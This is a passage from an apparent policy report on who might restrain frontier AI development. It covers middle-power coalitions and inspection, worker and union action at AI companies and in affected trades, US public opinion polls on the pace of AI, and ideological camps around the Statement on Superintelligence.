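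If an AI project could cause $10 trillion of damage to coalition members, an embargo to stop it is worth carrying out when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 4 percentage points. The threat is therefore believable only if the members take catastrophic risk seriously, and according to the Stanford memo, many governments do not. The embargo would also mainly hurt the United States, because the Netherlands already withholds ASML's best machines from China. The United States would probably see it as siding with China.

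The United States could retaliate by restricting chip exports, imposing tariffs, or using its role in the members' defence as leverage. Taiwan, which relies on American help against a Chinese invasion, would be very unlikely to join. The United States could also offer one member a private deal. This would quickly break a coalition whose members all sell the same thing, such as cheap electricity, because the defector could supply what the others withheld. A private deal would do less damage if each member made a different essential part, but then one country might bear nearly all the losses from an embargo while the rest benefited.

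The middle powers could instead threaten to build their own frontier AI, but they have not committed enough money to make the threat convincing. Brookings estimates that even an effort limited to robotics and industry would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The European Union is currently offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

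Most proposals for middle powers seek access to frontier AI, and some would speed up the race. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that rich democracies help the United States beat China in return for lasting access to American technology. That might be a good bargain for Britain or Japan, but it would also give China more reason to hurry. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) instead proposes a coalition that would forbid dangerous AI research among its members, monitor compliance and use trade restrictions to bring in other countries, eventually including the United States and China. This plan addresses the danger directly, but members would have to bear the costs of an embargo, and most have shown no sign of accepting them.

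Joint purchasing is a more modest form of pressure. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool public contracts in areas such as hospitals, railways and electricity grids to support their own suppliers. These contracts could also require independent safety tests from any developer that bids. Governments can credibly refuse to buy an untested system for a power station because they have their own reasons not to want one. But a purchasing rule covers only what a company sells, not the models it uses internally.

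Middle powers may have most to offer as inspectors. The United States and China would each find it hard to let the other's officials into a data centre, but might accept inspectors from a country with no frontier AI company to protect. Countries that make chips, or the machines used to produce them, could help count the chips, and countries that host data centres could open them to inspectors. Either step would cost far less than an embargo, and both would make verification easier.

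Smaller countries have made such an offer before. In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was willing, but the United States declined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provided for monitoring stations in about 90 countries. Scientists from Sweden and elsewhere had spent two decades working out how such a network could tell an explosion from an earthquake, so when the nuclear powers wanted one, much of the method was ready.

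## Can workers restrain AI development by acting together?

Workers can in principle stop AI development, which smaller countries can offer to inspect but cannot stop. A strike succeeds when the employer would lose more by holding out than by giving in, and the workers can stay out long enough to show this. Three groups of workers have tried to influence AI, from very different positions.

| Group | What they can withhold | How easily employers can replace them | What they stand to lose |
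|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of frontier AI companies | Research skill, and knowledge of what happens inside | Hard for now, easier as AI automates research | Shares, careers and sometimes visas |
| Unionised workers in trades that AI affects | Scripts, performances and other work with a deadline | Hard if the union covers most skilled people | Months of pay |
| Data workers and moderators | Labels, ratings and moderation | Easy, since contractors can move the work abroad | Most or all of their income |

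### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They thought society might need a way to buy time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

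Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, listed Amodei, two of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the first to sign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reported that it later passed 1,300, with signatures from nearly a dozen companies.

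Support varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that only SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused the signatories of playing down the danger by not mentioning that AI could destroy civilisation, which many experts think is possible. Mowshowitz thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

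OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore fairly safe for staff, so it is weak evidence that they could restrain a company against its will. But it also gave rivals information. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about a concern and knows that the others know. In a trust dilemma, common knowledge can make each side more willing to hold back.

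### When staff opposed their employers

Google's staff won a clear victory in 2018. Several thousand of them asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Staff have found it harder to win since then. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, arguing that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The number of signatures later approached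 a thousand (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). More than 580 Google employees, 20 of them directors or vice presidents, then asked their chief executive to refuse a classified military contract, but The Next Web reported that Google signed it anyway.

Some of Google DeepMind's British staff have turned to unions as a more durable way to organise. In April, 98 percent of Communication Workers Union members at the company who voted backed unionising. According to Middle East Eye, they want Google to restore its promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They have also considered "research strikes". Google declined to recognise the unions in May but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

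On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published on 1 December, puts it at 1,200 and describes the vote as coming soon.

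Even if Google staff win union recognition, they might not get what they want. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it normally requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could negotiate over all three and keep every military contract. Staff would still gain union officials who do not depend on Google for their wages, and a lawful way to organise a strike over their own working conditions.

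### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the company's own inquiry. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the details, but insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

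*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accounts of the three safety researchers. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's work.

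Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI included METR among its embedded evaluators in November, which is evidence against the researchers' worst fears. But a dismissal can frighten colleagues whatever the reason, especially if they never learn exactly what was prohibited. In 2024 OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half signed anonymously.

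Other employees leave voluntarily. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. A resignation can draw public attention, but it also leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee.

### Shares and automation

Many employees of frontier companies own shares, which affect their willingness to stop work in two ways. Suppose a researcher has $2 million of shares that she can keep and another $2 million that she will receive only if she stays at the company. If the company dismisses her for stopping work, she loses the second $2 million. If the stoppage succeeds and reduces the company's value by 10 percent, she loses up to $400,000. The fall in share value would affect her even if only her colleagues stopped work, so it gives her a reason to hope that nobody stops but does not penalise her for joining them.

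In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board gave way within five days, making this the most effective staff revolt in the industry's history. Many employees admired Altman, but they also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his departure put that sale in doubt.

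A company that wants to pause AI development may have to win over its own staff. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that researchers angry about a pause might secretly break it or leave for a rival. It suggests early warning, other projects to work on, and even several years of paid time off.

Wealth can also make resistance easier. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth can go without a salary for much longer than most strikers could.

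Automation is a greater threat to their leverage. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code. If a strike by half of a company's researchers would otherwise cut progress by half, AI agents that could take over four fifths of the strikers' work would limit the fall to a tenth. But research also involves choosing experiments and checking results, and the people who do this may be harder to spare when each of them directs a hundred agents. Their leverage will disappear only when AI can do those tasks too. Researchers who expect that to happen soon have a reason to act early, and those who want to keep their influence have a reason to slow the automation of their own work.

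### A pledge that binds only if others sign

A researcher who stops work alone loses a salary and barely slows the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge. Each person who signs would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees of every frontier company also signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research. A website would keep the names secret until the condition was met and publish only the number of signatures at each company, without naming the company.

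The proposal draws on the example of biologists who agreed not to create mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Its proposer did not intend to run the scheme and suggested first surveying researchers on whether any version would appeal to them.

To see what the condition changes, suppose a slowdown needs 300 researchers to stop. Each of them values it at 30 and loses 10 by stopping. Let *s* be the probability that exactly 299 others take part, so that one more person makes the difference, and *p* the probability that 300 or more do so anyway. The expected gain from joining, compared with staying out, is

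- 30*s* − 10 for someone who stops work unconditionally;
- 20*s* − 10*p* for someone who signs the conditional pledge.

If *s* and *p* are both 1 percent, the expected value of stopping unconditionally is −9.7, and that of signing the pledge is +0.1. The pledge helps because a person who signs loses nothing if too few others sign.

The pledge does not remove free riding. If it becomes popular and *p* rises to 20 percent while *s* stays at 1 percent, signing is worth −1.8, because the slowdown will probably not depend on any one signature. A sponsor could offset this by paying everyone who signed if the pledge failed, which economists call a dominance assurance contract. The pledge has a 79 percent chance of failing in this example, so the payment would have to be worth about 2.3, or roughly $11,400 a person if the loss of 10 stands for $50,000.

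The practical difficulties are at least as serious:

- **Secrecy.** The website must check that people work where they claim without alerting their employers. The proposer knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. After the October dismissals, few employees would want their name on a list that might leak.
- **Visas.** About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and the pledge might last for six months.
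- **Replacement.** Companies could hire other people or rely more on AI, which may not need a human replacement for long.
- **Rival laboratories.** The proposal names seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face punishment by the state. If each company independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching its quota, all seven would do so only 21 percent of the time. If SpaceXAI's chance were 10 percent, the figure would fall below 3 percent.

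The condition would be easier to meet if it left out the reluctant companies. But a commenter on the proposal estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage without them would probably give them the lead. People rarely give up months of pay over a danger they do not believe in, so a shorter stoppage might still be worthwhile as a warning to governments.

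### What unions have won

Hollywood's writers had no need of a secret website. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, already covered about 11,500 people who wrote most of the country's films and television dramas. They struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors joined them in July. The writers' agreement with the studios included four terms on AI:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or fee.
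- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- The union kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is forbidden.

Video game performers reached an agreement in 2025 after striking for almost eleven months. Under the agreement, companies need a performer's consent to create a digital replica. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops an employer from using replicas of the strikers to break it. AI researchers have no equivalent protection against an employer using the agents they train to break a strike.

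These agreements control how particular employers use AI but have done little to influence its development. In December 2024 the writers' guild complained that studios had done nothing while technology companies trained models on its members' work. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney six months later, but in December 2025 Disney announced a deal to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. The guild objected but could not prevent the deal.

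The contract did not guarantee writers work either, because a union that can bar studios from replacing writers with chatbots still can't make them order more series. Television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, by the guild's count, though the strike itself and the end of the streaming boom are more likely causes than AI.

Most people whose jobs AI threatens have weaker organisations or none. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Translators and customer service staff often compete with people in other countries, so if they strike, companies can send the work abroad.

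### Data workers and moderators

Data workers face the most severe form of this problem. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data labellers later set up their own association, and in 2025 moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance. So far these organisations have given workers publicity and legal support, but have not won them a contract comparable to the Hollywood writers'.

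Moderators have gained more through the courts, though slowly. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to about 11,000 American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. That came to less than $5,000 each on average, before legal fees. In Kenya, Daniel Motaung sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in 2022, alleging that Sama had fired him for organising a union. More than 180 moderators brought another case after Sama closed its moderation business in 2023. They said the next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama.

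Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because a contractor had employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed the cases to continue. The court did not decide whether Meta did anything wrong, but its ruling makes subcontracting a less reliable way for a foreign company to pass risks to workers, because the company may have to defend itself where the workers live.

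A favourable judgment would not prevent Meta from sending the work elsewhere. Moderators in Europe can be replaced too. In 2025 TikTok planned to replace about 150 in Berlin with AI and outside contractors. They went on strike, and their union asked for severance pay and longer notice. These were sensible demands for workers who had little hope of keeping their jobs, but meeting them would not have slowed AI development. Doctors, lawyers and programmers who grade a model's answers may have more leverage than other data workers, since they are scarcer and have other sources of income.

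### Do these workers want the same thing?

Protecting jobs and preventing catastrophe often require different measures. A studio could keep all its writers and an AI company could still lose control of a model. A limit on training more powerful models might reduce that danger, but companies could still replace translators with existing models, and many data labellers would lose work. Even the staff of frontier companies have aims other than restraining AI development. Google could meet all of the DeepMind organisers' demands on weapons without slowing its work on superintelligence.

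Researchers, labellers and moderators share an interest in safety measures that rely on human work. If companies had to wait before using a new model to automate research, researchers would keep their influence for longer and a dangerous acceleration might slow. If a person had to check an AI system's most serious decisions, moderators and other reviewers would have more work, provided their employer gave them enough time to check properly. Legal protection for people who report dangers would also help both a labeller bound by a non-disclosure agreement and a researcher who talks to METR.

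Olson argued that large lobbies usually survive as by-products of organisations that give their members something else, which suggests how an alliance might form. Many people will pay union dues for help with wages or an unfair dismissal, and the union can spend part of the money lobbying for safety laws. The Communication Workers Union, most of whose members work in post and telecoms, is already supporting some of the best-paid researchers in Britain. But its leaders also answer to the postal workers, and would find it hard to justify spending much on preventing a distant catastrophe while sorting machines threatened those workers' jobs.

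## Do class and ideology decide who wants AI slowed?

Most members of a union that campaigned for slower AI would probably support the campaign. In the United States, most Democrats, Republicans and independents think AI is moving too fast, as do most people in every age group. Party usually affects these views more than education or income does, and it has the largest effect on whom people say they trust to act.

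### What people say about the pace of AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as an option. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent chose too quickly, 19 percent the right pace and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent were unsure. In late September the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, even though almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was unsure.

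People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without weighing the drawbacks of slowing it, so questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. In December 2025, Fox News found that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of China. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, asked 3,128 adults in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

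Few of these people want AI to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development without ending it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slowdown, reported that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute's aim is a reason for some caution about its poll, but pollsters with no such aim have reported similar figures.

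### Where party matters

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. When YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI at the end of May, Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53 percent of 4,531 adults polled feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds that year and asked those who were employed whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

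| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI could put someone in my household out of work | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| I worry about losing my own job or hours to AI | Annenberg, 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
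| The US should develop AI with a large group of allies | Gallup, 2025 | 58% | 30% | 28 |

The first two rows cover nearly the same question, four months apart. Between the two polls, several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have followed him. The polls also used different wording and samples, which could explain part of the change.

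Confidence in the government seems to depend on who runs it. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats were 12 points more likely to lack confidence in them.

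A large majority of the public wants restraint on AI but does not agree on who should impose it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Another survey, by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses on AI.

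The parties disagree most about international agreements. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters in May, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When Gallup offered a third choice, working with a small group of close allies, only 19 percent of Republicans chose working independently. The questions were not identical, but many Republicans who dislike global coordination may accept working with a few allies.

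### Where class matters, and where it does not

Education makes little difference to the fear of losing work. Reuters found that the 53 percent who feared a job loss in their household were spread fairly evenly across education levels. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that doubts about the government's AI policy were also common at every level of education.

Party could be masking a class difference, because graduates now lean towards the Democrats and Democrats worry more. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 45 percent of other people are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. The 14-point gap between the parties in the Reuters poll would then make graduates about 2 points more likely to fear a job loss. Since the poll found little difference between graduates and other people, those without degrees may be about 2 points more likely to fear a job loss than graduates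 of the same party. That difference is much smaller than the one between the parties.

Income matters somewhat more. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 56 percent of people with incomes under $50,000 were worried about jobs, compared with 47 percent of those with higher incomes. But some of the people worried about jobs might prefer retraining or a tax on automation to slowing AI development.

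The owners of capital have the most to gain from AI and the most influence over it, but ordinary polls include too few of them to show whether their views differ from other people's. A survey of 2,140 adults includes about 21 people from the richest 1 percent, and a result for such a small group could be wrong by 20 percentage points either way.

Age predicts very little. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about AI's speed than people over 60. But another poll, in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found voters over 64 more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast.

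### Other countries, experts and executives

Attitudes to AI often differ more between countries than within them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

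One of the largest of these surveys, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Within countries, however, people with degrees or higher incomes tended to trust it more. Online samples in poorer countries contain too many educated city dwellers, which may explain part of the difference between countries. Trust doesn't fully show whether people want AI slowed, since someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still want its developer to slow down.

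American AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew questioned 1,013 people who had presented or written work for AI conferences, and 73 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect a positive effect on the economy (69 to 21 percent) and medical care (84 to 44 percent). But 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

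AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In a survey of 2,778 of them in late 2023, about 35 percent thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, and 38 percent thought faster progress would be. They answered long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

There is little evidence on what executives think. At a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42 percent of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The sample was small and not random, but it shows that people who expect to profit from AI can also fear it. The heads of AI companies who endorsed pacing in 2026 are further examples.

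### The main outlooks

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain divides the debate into accelerationists, safetyists and sceptics. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, uses these categories to explain why regulation stalls. Describing who would join which agreement requires more than three groups, because some people support speed only to beat China, and populists and religious critics have their own reasons for restraint. The last column of the table is an inference from what each group has argued.

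| Outlook | Main fear | Whom it trusts to act | What it would probably refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe first | Extinction or loss of control | Governments together, with independent inspectors | A deal that relies on companies' promises |
| Present harms first | Discrimination, fraud and corporate power | Courts, regulators and unions | A law that covers only future systems |
| Faster progress | Lives and growth lost to delay | Entrepreneurs and open competition | A moratorium, or licences to train models |
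| American lead | Chinese dominance | The US government and American companies | A limit that China could secretly break |
| Left-wing populism | Mass unemployment and rule by the rich | Elected legislatures and unions | A deal that leaves all the gains with owners |
| Right-wing populism | Silicon Valley's power over work and family | State and national governments | Control by a global body |
| Religious criticism | Loss of human dignity and responsibility | Public institutions, including international ones | Legal personhood for AI, or machines that decide whom to kill |

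Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk, rank catastrophe above AI's other harms. A society can compensate the victims of a biased hiring system or rebuild a bank's network, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Roussel and colleagues note that, in surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, so critics can reasonably ask how much power governments should gain because of them.

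The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. On this view, bias, fraud and corporate concentration are more urgent than a hypothetical superintelligence because they already have victims, and courts and agencies know a good deal about protecting them. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Tran adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing, and argues that regulators should separate chips, clouds and models as Congress once separated railways from coal mines.

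The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Others who oppose slowing AI think a pause could itself be dangerous. If companies stopped training larger models for two years while algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same computers could do 36 times as much when the pause ended. Society would then face one large jump in AI capability instead of several smaller ones. This second argument is weaker if a pause also slows work on algorithms or if researchers use the time to make the next models safer.

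People who see an American lead as the safeguard assume that someone will build superintelligence, and they would prefer that a country with elections and independent courts do it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Like most objections to a slowdown, this one applies mainly to one country stopping alone. It also has less public support than its prominence in Washington suggests. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults considered competing with China a highly important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

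Populists argue that a few companies are changing everyone's working life without their consent. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has proposed a "robot tax" to pass some of the gains from automation to the workers it displaces. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants compulsory audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, helped organise opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws because he saw it as favouring Silicon Valley. All three could support the same audit law, but they would probably disagree about unions, taxes and the United Nations.

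Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic teaching holds that a person's worth does not depend on being useful, which gives the Church a reason to defend people whose labour nobody needs. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thinks many of the ethical principles are already known and the world needs institutions to apply them, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

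Not all religious critics want to slow every kind of AI. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favour of rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases. They opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many in the present-harms camp think warnings of extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. If the claim is right, the two camps compete for public concern and have good reason not to campaign together.

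In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a threat to humanity's survival, covered its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or covered its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

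The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Concern about immediate harms was much higher than concern about extinction whichever headlines people read, so it had plenty of room to fall if the extinction headlines had distracted them.

Other surveys suggest that people can have both worries at once. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control had almost equal support. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and in the same interview mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

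But the experiments measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines. They cannot show what years of such coverage would do, and they did not study people whose jobs involve deciding which issues get attention. Voters can easily worry about two dangers at once, but legislatures have limited time. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and moves three of them from fraud to extinction, victims of fraud get less attention even if voters care about them as much as before. Newspaper editors and charitable foundations face similar choices. To test whether warnings of extinction divert these institutions from other harms, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants before and after prominent warnings.

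Hoes and Gilardi also did not examine motives. An AI company might still talk about distant dangers in the hope of avoiding questions about present ones, even if the tactic does not work on the public.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

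The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, along with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The short preamble lists economic obsolescence, loss of civil liberties and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction, so signatories could agree on the prohibition while fearing different things.

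The demand also required little of most signatories. A broadcaster or a friar gives up nothing if nobody builds superintelligence, while the heads of the leading AI companies, who would have had to change their plans, did not sign. The Statement is good evidence that opponents can agree on a boundary, but weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices to enforce it.

### When a demand becomes a law

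Legislators who wanted to enact the Statement would have to settle several questions that it leaves open:

- How can a law define superintelligence before anyone has built it?
- What share of scientists makes a consensus, and who counts as a scientist?
- Does public support mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress, and must other countries agree too?
- Who enforces the prohibition, and with what penalties?
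- Does it still apply if China refuses to join?

Almost any answer will lose some supporters. If an international agency enforces the prohibition, right-wing populists may leave. If the United States acts alone, people who fear China will object. A definition narrow enough to spare today's products might satisfy investors but do nothing for people worried about present harms. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 bans systems with listed "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence, so anyone who thinks the list is too long or too short has a reason to oppose it.

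If each of the five answers displeases a fifth of the original supporters, chosen at random each time, only about a third will be happy with the whole law. More may vote for it, because people often accept a bill they partly dislike, but only if it also contains something they care about.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and independent audits from developers of large models and made them liable for harm. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. As Tran describes it, the new bill acknowledged catastrophic risk, protected whistleblowers, set up a fund for public computing and reduced the compliance burden. People who feared catastrophe, people concerned about present harms and people who wanted faster progress each got something, and even some opponents of the earlier bill praised the new one. But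 SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

Such a mixed coalition can block a law more easily than pass one, because its members do not have to agree on what should replace it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Senators could oppose the ban because they wanted strict AI laws or because they wanted their own states to decide.

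## How do conflicts over gains and costs shape AI laws?

The AI industry lost the Senate vote over a ban on state AI laws, even though it had a lot to gain from the ban and few voters were paying attention. The usual theory of lobbying predicts that an industry will win under those conditions.

### Why small groups usually win

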